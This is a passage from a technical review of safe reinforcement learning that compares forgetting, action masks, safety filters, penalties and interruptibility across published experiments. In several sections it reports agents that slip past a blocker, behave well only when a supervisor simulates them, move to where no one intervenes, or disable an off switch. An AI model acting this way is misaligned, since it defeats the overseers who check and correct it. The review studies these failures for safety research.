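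Saunders and colleagues took the table as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. It certainly links the problem to continued learning, but it doesn't show how much comes from the lack of recent disasters and how much from churn, which can change a policy within a few updates. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because replaying old disasters supplies the missing examples but may do little about rapid changes between replays.

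### A gap in the blocker

The first Road Runner blocker failed for a different reason. In a known exploit, the agent dies at a precise moment so that it repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on the harder Level 2. The blocker stopped the usual version of this exploit, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had probably failed to recognise this unusual position.

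The agent could return to this catastrophe without forgetting anything, because dying earned a high reward and the same classifier controlled both blocking and penalties. When the classifier missed a catastrophic action, that action was neither blocked nor penalised. A separate penalty for each lost life would still have applied.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent still died sometimes.

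### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to isolate the forgetting problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to s. If it goes past either end, it falls and the run ends. The best policy is to move right when s is below some threshold and left when s is above it.

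A DQN quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with more training it came to always move right. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. Everywhere the agent still went, higher ground had given more reward. A network with no recent falls to learn from can easily extrapolate that trend to the edge and beyond.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, F(s), that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the last k states before it go into a "danger buffer" and the earlier states of that run go into a "safe buffer". The fear network takes half of every training batch from each, so danger makes up half of its examples however rarely the agent now falls. The main network's learning target becomes

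y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

which is the usual Q-learning target minus a fear term of weight λ.

An ordinary penalty enters the data only when the agent falls. The fear term lowers the target whenever the agent comes within about k steps of falling, so the agent can receive the warning without falling again. This seems to matter more than the extra memory, since Lipton and colleagues found that an ordinary DQN did no better when they showed it its past catastrophes more often.

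A permanent fear term could make the agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this cost, assuming an accurate fear network. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best ordinary policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under the fear term loses at most λε in average reward. The proof is short:

- The ordinary best policy incurs the fear penalty at most a fraction ε of the time, so its average with the penalty included is at most λε lower than usual.
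- The best policy under the fear term does at least as well on that penalised measure.
- Its true average reward is at least as high as its penalised one, because the true reward leaves out the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. If the best policy were in danger 0.1 per cent of the time, the loss would be at most 0.04. If it were in danger more than 2.5 per cent of the time, the bound would exceed 1, the largest possible loss, and would guarantee nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the best policy spends the most time close to disaster.

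With k set to 5, every intrinsic-fear agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents needed an earlier warning to balance a pole on a moving cart. With a small k, some survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failures, the fear network reacted only in the last five moves, too late for the agent to recover. When Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20, the agents far outperformed ordinary DQNs.

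In the Atari experiments, intrinsic fear raised scores and reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it raised scores while deaths stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have been trading deaths for points. λ was only 0.5 in these games, so the fear penalty may have been small enough for points to outweigh it.

Intrinsic fear makes avoidance last under continued training, as long as the fear network stays connected. The method has no way to preserve that avoidance in the main network if someone removes the fear term and training continues.

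Researchers still use separate stores of dangerous experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall within a fixed number of steps. It keeps safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draws a fixed share from each, because falls become rare as the robot improves and the network could otherwise forget earlier kinds of failure. As in *FAITH*, the store protects only the network that recognises danger from forgetting.

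### Forbidding past mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, return to the lookup table, but only for catastrophic mistakes. Each time the agent makes one, their algorithm, ShieldPPO, records the state and action, and an action mask then blocks that action in that state. The policy is still a neural network and can drift, but the mask prevents the agent from repeating a recorded mistake.

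Shperberg and colleagues tested it in LavaGrid, where an agent earns 10 points for crossing a grid and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94 per cent of episodes have no lava, but the lava can be arranged in about 2 × 10²⁵ ways. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement. The rarest arrangements all share one code.

Across five runs, ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Only ShieldPPO reliably found the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stay still, which Shperberg and colleagues attribute to the repeated large penalties. When ten agents shared one table of mistakes, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

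LavaGrid is close to an ideal case for this method. It is designed so that lava on one square doesn't help predict lava on the next, so a network gains nothing from generalising. ShieldPPO also relies on three strong assumptions: the states are discrete, the mistakes are few enough to store, and the agent learns exactly which action was the mistake. In a continuous world, an agent practically never meets the same state twice, so a table of exact states would be useless. A car crash doesn't identify the mistaken action, because the crash may have become unavoidable several actions earlier.

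A network trained on the recorded mistakes could recognise similar ones, but Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that it could also let the agent repeat old ones. They suggest combining a table for known mistakes with a network for new ones. Either way, the agent must make each unfamiliar kind of mistake at least once, so neither approach is enough when a single mistake is unacceptable.

### Safety when the task changes

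An agent that keeps learning after deployment may face new tasks as well as the old one. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still follow an unchanged safety rule when their tasks change. In one of their benchmarks, a simulated robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the agent is penalised for tipping it over.

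They compared standard PPO with several methods that address safety, forgetting or both. *Constrained policy optimisation* is designed to keep the expected cost of each new policy below a limit. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. *Safe EWC* does the same and also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

| Method | Average success rate | Average total cost per job |
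|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |

The costs varied so much that their standard deviations were close to or above the averages, so small differences in the last column mean little. The changes of task are more informative. Under constrained policy optimisation, the cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button. That might only be because a new movement brings new ways to hit a mug. But the cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already trained on that task.

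Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14 per cent of the jobs. An arm that seldom finishes a job may also have fewer chances to knock over a mug, so remembering to avoid mugs may not fully explain its low cost. Safe EWC did better on a simulated running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg under a constant speed limit, with a slightly higher reward than constrained policy optimisation, a similar cost and much less forgetting.

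EWC without a safety penalty preserves whatever the agent learned from the reward, including unsafe behaviour. In an earlier study of the running robot, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) found that such an agent ignored the speed limit and ran as fast as it could. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes more generally that a robot can keep its skill at a task but stop performing it safely. Designers therefore have to measure skill and safety separately after each round of training.

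### Do large pretrained models forget less?

The Atari agents had small networks trained from scratch. Large pretrained models sometimes forget much less under RL. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, when both reached similar performance on a new task. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent after RL on a series of other tasks.

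Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found the same in large models that control robots from images and written instructions. They trained the models on one task after another with on-policy RL and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points. On one set of tasks, they then removed each ingredient in turn:

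| Training | Loss of success on earlier tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large model, RL and LoRA | 0.3 |
| Small network of 12 million parameters | 11.4 |
| Large model and RL, without LoRA | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of RL | 78.7 |

Part of their explanation is that on-policy RL reinforces only actions the policy already takes, so it can't suddenly make a nearly impossible action likely. But the Pong agent also learned on-policy, and its probability of a catastrophic action still climbed from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that on-policy RL isn't enough by itself. Updates for a new task barely disturbed the weights that mattered for earlier tasks in their large model, but interfered far more in the small network.

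In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the optimistic view. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets that the models might have seen before, so they trained models on five recent sets of visual reasoning problems, one after another. With one standard RL method, average accuracy was 70.07 per cent when measured just after training on each task, but had fallen to 55.93 per cent by the end of the sequence.

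Many RL methods penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, but this safeguard didn't reliably prevent forgetting. The penalty measures drift on data from the current task, whereas Luo and colleagues show that forgetting depends on drift on the old tasks, which can be large even when the measured drift is small. Similarly, when an agent has learned to avoid a cliff, its current data contain no steps at the edge, so a drift penalty computed from those data can't directly stop its behaviour there from changing. Luo and colleagues had more success by holding in place the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which raised the final accuracy to 67.32 per cent.

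The forgetting that Saunders and colleagues observed in 2017 is thus still a problem for small networks, and it can occur in large ones. It is less clear how strongly it affects a large model's avoidance of disasters, because these experiments on pretrained models measured skill at tasks, and later fine-tuning can erode a language model's safety training even when its skills survive. A fall of 2 percentage points is minor for a skill, but if an agent that had always avoided a catastrophic action became 2 points less reliable, it would take that action once in every 50 opportunities.

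## What an agent learns when the action is blocked

A penalised agent learns from the catastrophes it causes, but it can forget what it learned once they stop. If a block never fails, the agent causes no catastrophes to learn from. What it learns instead depends on whether the block acts before or after the agent chooses an action, and on which action the learning rule credits with the reward.

### Before the choice or after it

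*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* bases both kinds of block on the same risk calculation. The software uses a model of the environment to calculate each action's risk, the probability of an eventual disaster if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The action mask permits only actions whose risk is below a set threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies. The safety filter replaces a chosen action whose risk is above the threshold with a fallback, such as braking, doing nothing, or the safe action with the highest value estimate.

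In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how to turn a mask into a filter and a filter into a mask. A mask can permit exactly the choices that a filter would leave unchanged, and a filter can redistribute a forbidden action's probability among the safe ones. Suppose a policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.5 and two safe actions 0.3 and 0.2. With either block, the safe actions take effect 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The two agents look the same to an observer, but they can learn differently because only the agent with the filter sometimes chooses an action that isn't carried out.

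### A masked action gets no update

Huang and Ontañón show what a mask does to a policy gradient in a task that ends after one choice. Each of the agent's four actions has a logit of 1, and therefore a probability of 0.25, and earns a reward of 1. The agent picks the first action. The table gives the resulting updates with and without a mask on the third action. The last column is a further calculation in which the masked update is applied once, with a step size of 1, and the mask is then removed.

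| Action | Update without a mask | Update with the third action masked | Probability once the mask is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen) | +0.75 | +0.67 | 0.44 |
| Second | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| Third (masked) | −0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Fourth | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.16 |

The mask replaces the third logit with a huge negative constant, such as −100 million, before the softmax. The original logit then has no influence on the agent's choice, so its gradient is zero, and the agent learns neither to prefer the action nor to avoid it. The original logit keeps its initial value while training changes the others, and in this example the forbidden action ends up with a higher original logit than two permitted ones.

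Huang and Ontañón also prove that the masked update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. This helps the agent learn the task, but it also means that the training objective does not depend on how the policy would behave without the mask.

An action the agent never takes can still become less likely when other actions become more likely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports something similar in language-model agents that had to decide whether to give up a familiar action after it failed. When the researchers made switching rare in the training text, RL didn't discover it and made it even rarer. A masked action can also become less likely in this way, but not because it is dangerous.

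In "naive" masking, the agent chooses with the mask on, but the software computes the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. The masked action's logit can then receive a nonzero update, whose direction depends on the sign of the reward. In the four-action example, the logit falls by 0.25 only because the reward is positive, though the fall resembles learned avoidance. If every action earned −1, the logit would rise by 0.25. If the software used advantages that average zero over the agent's actual choices, the expected change would be zero.

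### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón also tested their masked µRTS agents without the mask. With it, the agents had earned the full return of 40 on every map. The mask had covered two parts of each command, which unit acts and which unit it attacks.

| Map | Return without the mask | Invalid selections per episode | Selections of units the agent did not own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 17.57 |
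| 10 × 10 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 7.75 |
| 16 × 16 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 0.52 |
| 24 × 24 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.94 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the agents made errors in roughly 40 per cent of their choices on the smallest map and 75 per cent on the largest. Random choices would have produced about 175 errors on the smallest map and 199 on the largest, so the agents learned something about which units to select. Rewarded choices probably raised the scores of useful squares above those of squares whose scores the mask had left unchanged. The same lead in score has less effect on a large map because there are more squares to choose from. If one square's score is 3 higher than every other, the agent selects it with a probability of 0.59 when there are 14 other squares, but only 0.03 when there are 574.

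Huang and Ontañón stress that these agents still behaved usefully and did much better than penalised agents. The mask-trained agents did earn higher returns on the larger maps, where no penalised agent averaged more than 1, but they were worse at avoiding the forbidden action. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 also earned 40, and they made 0.02 errors per episode, compared with about 81 for the mask-trained agents. If the forbidden action were catastrophic, the mask-trained agents would cause a disaster every two or three steps.

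### When the forbidden action is useful elsewhere

Masking an action prevents updates through its logit only in the states where the mask forbids it. A neural network uses the same weights in other states, so if the action is permitted and rewarded there, training can raise its logit in every state, including those where it is forbidden.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured this with the "descend" command in Craftax. The mask prevented the suppression seen in unmasked agents, so the command stayed likely at staircases. But the underlying policy's probability for the command in states where it was invalid also rose, from 0.023 before training to about 0.3 to 0.5, and only the mask stopped the agent from choosing it there.

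In the cliff walk, learning to move down into the goal can also strengthen the agent's preference for moving down in neighbouring squares, where that move is fatal. A mask prevents the falls that would correct this, so an agent trained with a mask could be more inclined to step off the edge than an untrained one.

Zabounidis and colleagues trace the problem to the network's internal features. In agents trained with a mask, the features of states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with those of states where it was invalid. Because an external mask determined which actions were valid, nothing in training pushed the network to tell the two kinds of state apart.

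In the same experiments, mask-trained agents in Craftax fell to an average return of −0.9 without the true mask, whichever of three network designs they used. In a simpler game with doors, the average fell from at least 0.9 to between 0.1 and 0.3. These drops are harder to interpret because the evaluation compared true masks with *predicted* ones. According to an appendix, returns collapsed because these agents had no trained component for predicting validity. The scores may therefore reflect a missing or meaningless predicted mask rather than the policy choosing freely among all actions (43 in Craftax).

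The return of −0.9, which barely varied, supports this reading. Craftax awards at least 1 point for each achievement, deducts 0.1 for each health point lost and gives no penalty for an invalid command. The return therefore suggests that the agents lost nine health points and achieved practically nothing. If they had only wasted half their turns, they would probably have achieved something, as the µRTS agents did. The result shows that this system failed without its true mask, but it doesn't measure how often the policy attempts forbidden actions without a mask.

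### Predicting the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues repaired the failure by giving the network a second task. Besides choosing actions, it had to predict which of them were valid:

- A small output unit for each action estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. These units share the network's internal features with the policy.
- During training, hand-written rules supply both the true mask and the correct answers for the predictions. The prediction error, multiplied by 10, is added to the ordinary PPO loss.
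- Errors count for more when they would change the policy's behaviour more. A mistake about an action the agent is likely to choose therefore matters more than one about an action it would ignore anyway.
- At deployment, the agent masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

The table shows average returns in Craftax. The hybrid network combines a transformer layer with layers of another type of sequence model.

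| Network | Mask in training, true mask in test | Mask in training, no true mask in test | Mask and prediction in training, predicted mask in test | No mask in training or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

Learning to predict validity lowered the correlation between valid and invalid states to about 0.4. The weighting of errors also affected performance. With a standard loss that ignores how errors affect the policy, the hybrid network scored only 21.2 under its own predictions.

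The repaired agent still acts under a mask, but now produces the mask itself. Its policy hasn't learned to avoid the forbidden actions without one. This may be enough for many purposes, because the agent no longer needs an external mask. But the protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's predictions. With 43 predictions per state, 99 per cent accuracy still means about one error in every two or three states. A wasted turn does little harm in Craftax, but a predictor that guards against catastrophes would need to make far fewer errors, especially ones that let a dangerous action through.

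Another comparison in the same work suggests that agents learned the rule from the labels and that the true mask added little. Agents that learned to predict validity without ever training under a mask did so equally well.

### Which action gets the credit

When a filter blocks an agent's action, it sends the environment a safe replacement. The designer must decide which action to store with the reward. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between learning from the proposed action, the replacement, or both. The designer can also penalize the agent for proposing the blocked action.

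The task with three actions illustrates the difference. The safe action earns 1, the idle action earns 0, and the disastrous action earns 2 before any penalty. Suppose a silent filter always blocks the disastrous action, and a Q-learner starts with every estimate at 0.

| Action credited | Replacement | Final estimate for the disastrous action | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Safe | 1 | As good as the safe action |
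| Proposed | Idle | 0 | A wasted turn |
| Replacement | Either | 0, its starting value | None |

In the first row, the safe action and an attempt at disaster both earn 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. A policy-gradient learner that starts with equal probabilities gives both actions the same expected updates, so the probability of each approaches 0.5. The learner then earns the maximum reward and causes no disasters, but half its choices are attempts that would become disasters if someone removed the filter.

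An idle fallback does better here because the agent loses the reward it could have earned when it attempts the blocked action. This gives it a mild reason to choose the safe action, but no information about how bad the disaster is. If the filter is removed and no penalty replaces it, the agent begins to learn that the action is rewarding after one successful attempt with a reward of 2.

In the last row, the agent avoids the disastrous action only because its estimate for that action happened to start low and was never updated. Designers sometimes start all estimates high to encourage exploration. If the estimates here started at 5, the one for the safe action would fall towards 1 while the one for the disastrous action stayed at 5, and the agent would keep attempting the disastrous action forever.

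*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that crediting the replacement action suits off-policy learning better than on-policy learning. An on-policy update assumes that the current policy selected the action, which is false whenever the filter replaces it.

### Learning under interruption

A human overseer who takes control of a robot also replaces its actions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how to keep such interventions from distorting what the robot learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the overseer shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it gains an unintended reason to stay indoors.

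*Safe interruptibility* requires the agent to learn the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. "Safe" here means that interruptions don't bias learning, not that the agent avoids harm.

A task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows how algorithms can differ. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. It can earn 1 there too, but at least half the time an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0.

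- Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.
- Staying in the first state for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.
- With interruptions, moving to the second state is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. This counts one possible interruption and assumes a reward of 1 at every later step.

Q-learning assigns a value of 2 to moving and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 to staying once and then moving, so it favors moving. Its "max" is calculated as if the agent's best action will take effect in the next state. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, including a forced one, so the agent learns to stay where no one interrupts it. That is a form of avoidance, but it depends on the interruptions. If they stopped and training continued with enough exploration, moving would again become the better choice.

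SARSA needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When the overseer forces an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

These guarantees require every action to take effect infinitely often in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, exploration alone gives each of m actions a probability of at least 1/(mn) of taking effect on the nth visit to a state. For three actions, this adds up to about five expected disasters in the first million visits, and the expected total never stops growing. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and keeps the condition that interruptions can't happen all the time.

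The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an action that must never happen. If the block is perfect and the software credits the outcome to the replacement action, the agent never learns what the blocked action does. If the block sometimes fails, the agent learns the action's value from those failures. With a penalty of 100 for a disaster, the estimated value approaches −98 and the agent learns to avoid the action. If the reward omits the harm, the estimate approaches 2 and the agent attempts the action whenever it isn't exploring.

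### Ignoring the block or working around it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. Its model describes a task in the usual way but adds the probability that action a takes effect in state s, given the agent's whole policy. The block can therefore depend on what the agent would do in other situations as well as on its current choice.

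Langlois and Everitt show that on-policy algorithms can be indifferent to overrides, as off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier collection of test environments, had attributed this indifference to off-policy algorithms but not to on-policy ones such as SARSA. "Virtual" SARSA, which updates with an action drawn from its own policy, is on-policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical" SARSA, which updates with the action that took effect, accounts for overrides in later steps but not for one on its current choice. Evolution strategies, which search for whole policies with a high total reward, account for both.

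The test task has a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in simulation or in reality, but 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, honest completion earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The table shows the policies the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from these policies and the 10 per cent chance of ending up in the other setting.

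| Algorithm | Preferred setting | Behaviour in simulation | Attempt in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

None of the algorithms learned to stop exploiting the flaw outside the simulation. Q-learning and virtual SARSA kept trying and getting caught. Empirical SARSA moved to where no supervisor would intervene. Evolution strategies found a policy that passed the check by behaving well in the simulation, and it earned more than the 1.8 available for behaving well in both settings.

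Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A drop in interventions can therefore be a bad sign, since the agent may have found somewhere to take the action unobserved instead of giving it up.

Indifference to overrides also has a drawback. In a second test, an agent could press a button that disabled its off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the *intended* action would make Q-learning avoid the whisky, because the randomness would then count as part of the environment.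 The choice of which action to record also determines whether an agent behind a filter learns about the world with or without the filter.

### Blocking and the speed of learning

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found no sign that blocking slowed learning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, even though a blocked agent's choices don't have their usual effects. They treated moving the paddle above a speed limit as a catastrophe. One group of agents received a large negative reward for speeding, and a program blocked the other group's attempts. Over 16 trials, the blocked agents did much better early on. After 400,000 actions the unblocked agents had nearly caught up, but their total return over the whole period was about five times worse.

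When an agent tried to speed, the block kept it in the same state and gave it a large negative reward, so it could learn not to try speeding while it learned the task. Abel and colleagues also used blocking to speed up learning in a game where a taxi delivers a passenger. Their program blocked each attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place and gave a penalty of 0.01, which kept the agent out of a large and useless part of the game. Neither experiment tested the agents without the block.

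Silent masks can also speed up learning. In µRTS, Huang and Ontañón's masked agents found their first reward within 0.08 per cent of training, whereas penalised agents needed at least 0.4 per cent. Masked agents save time by never taking forbidden actions, but they also miss the experience that could have taught them to avoid those actions.

Blocking can still harm performance if it removes actions the agent needs. Abel and colleagues give a rule that prevents this when the supervisor's value estimates are wrong by at most β. The supervisor blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate can be at most β too low and another action's at most β too high. Every action the rule allows is at most 4β worse than the best. In the three-action task with a penalty of 100, the disastrous action is worth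 99 less than the safe one, so a supervisor whose estimates were off by up to 10 would still block the disastrous action and never the safe one.

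## Blocking the action, penalising the attempt, and removing the block

Blocking an action without penalising the attempt can leave the agent with no reason to avoid the action. Penalising each blocked attempt gives it one. If the agent learns from that penalty, a designer may be able to remove the block later, though researchers disagree about whether designers should.

### An intervention that ends the run

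Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turned this idea into a method called SAILR. It needs a *backup policy*, a controller that can keep the system safe when run from its starting position. The backup doesn't have to be good at the task, so for a simple moving robot it can just brake.

SAILR also needs an estimate of risk. Let D(s, a) be the probability of an eventual disaster if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy μ controls every later step, with later disasters counting for less. The backup takes over whenever

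D(s, a) − D(s, μ) > η,

where D(s, μ) is the risk of handing over immediately and η is a small threshold. Suppose that accelerating towards a cliff has a risk of 0.30 and braking has a risk of 0.01. The difference is 0.29, so with a threshold of 0.05 the backup brakes. If the robot is already sliding over the edge and both risks are 0.95, the difference is zero and the agent keeps control. A rule based on D(s, a) alone would intervene there too, although the backup could no longer help.

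The agent trains on a substitute problem in which an intervention ends the run:

- If the rule permits an action, the action takes effect and earns its usual reward.
- If the rule blocks an action, the backup steers the real system to safety. The training record stops at the agent's own choice, with a reward of −1 and nothing afterwards.
- An ordinary RL algorithm then learns from these records. Wagener and colleagues used PPO.

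When an attempt is blocked, the agent usually loses more from the forfeited future reward than from the −1 penalty. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a full run can be worth 100, and a blocked attempt forfeits whatever remains of it. A real disaster also earns 0 from then on but carries no penalty, so a blocked attempt is slightly worse for the agent than the disaster would be.

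### Safety and return without the block

If every state offers at least one permitted action, the best policy for the substitute problem never triggers an intervention. An agent that always chooses permitted actions earns at least 0 from then on, which is better than the −1 for triggering an intervention. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions *partial* if it leaves at least one action permitted in every state. Their rule guarantees this when the backup uses only actions available to the agent, because the least risky action in a state can't be riskier than the backup's choice.

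Without this property, the agent may accept the penalty in exchange for more reward. Suppose a robot can run at full speed and get a reward of 1 per step, but after 20 steps every available action triggers the block. Running at full speed is worth about 17.4, including the penalty, while a cautious pace that gets 0.1 per step forever is worth 10. The best policy is therefore to run at full speed and trigger the block, and once someone removes the block, the same policy leads to the disaster.

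Real training rarely finds the best policy exactly. Suppose the trained policy's return in the substitute problem is ε below the best possible, and an attempt costs λ, which is 1 in SAILR. Wagener and colleagues' results then give two limits on how the policy performs without the block:

- Probability of disaster ≤ D(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/λ
- Return lost ≤ (λ + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε

Here σ allows for risk estimates that are too low, and P is the probability that the comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger the block. The probabilities are discounted, so later events count for less.

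The safety guarantee is useful only if the backup is safe from the start, the risk estimates are not far below the true risk, and the learner comes close to the best policy. The guarantee on return also requires that good policies rarely need a blocked action. If the best route almost always triggers the block, P is close to 1, and with γ at 0.99 the limit on the loss is about 101, more than the highest possible return from a whole run.

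The hardest requirement to meet is a small ε. A policy that earns 99.9 when the best earns 100 has an ε of 0.1, which adds 10 percentage points to the permitted probability of disaster. Reducing this to 0.1 points would require a policy within 0.001 of the best return. Raising the penalty λ to 100 would have the same effect in theory, but a large penalty can make learning harder and so increase ε. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, which was also blocked and penalised, kept attempting catastrophic actions for as long as it kept learning. The guarantee also covers only the policy that training produced, so it no longer holds if the agent goes on learning without the block and the penalty.

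### A clean training record and an unsafe policy

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, comparing it with constrained policy optimisation and two methods that adjust the penalty during training. The first robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. Its backup policy was to brake. The team tested three versions of SAILR, which estimated risk using a trained network, an accurate model of the robot and a deliberately biased model, respectively. All three were safer than the other methods during and after training, and achieved higher return after training.

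The second robot, a running "half-cheetah", earned reward for forward speed but had to keep one part of its body within a given height range. Its backup policy reset the robot. One version of the block predicted the height after the next action and intervened if that height was close to the limit. Other versions used a model to look several steps ahead.

The one-step block allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed, while those trained with the longer look-ahead were safe. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step rule probably left the robot in states where every action triggered an intervention. The agent couldn't learn to choose a safe action in those states because there wasn't one. It needed to learn to avoid reaching them, but the rewards it earned on the way could outweigh the penalty.

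### Filter, penalty, both or neither

*CBF-RL* separates the effect of the penalty from that of the block. In its main experiment, a simulated robot must reach a goal in a walled area with round obstacles. The filter is based on a *control barrier function*, which here is the gap h between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter lets the robot close this gap at a speed of at most αh, so the robot must slow down as it gets closer.

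Suppose α is 1 per second and the gap is half a metre. The robot may then approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If its policy outputs an approach speed of 2 and a sideways speed of 1, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The penalty has two parts. One is the amount by which the requested approach speed exceeds the limit, here 1.5. The other rises from 0 towards 1 the more the filter changes the request. The experiment multiplied their sum by 100, so the penalty for this request would be about 250, while progress towards the goal earned at most 20 per step. All four variants also lost 1 for each collision, but an agent behind the filter rarely collides, so it rarely receives that penalty.

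The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The penalty accounts for nearly all the avoidance that remained once the filter was removed. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight environments in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The filter's main benefits came during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When the robot's movement was randomly disturbed in tests without the filter, success was 91.7 per cent after training with both and 87.6 per cent after training with the penalty alone. That gap is too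 large to be explained by the choice of test environments, but it could reflect variation between training runs.

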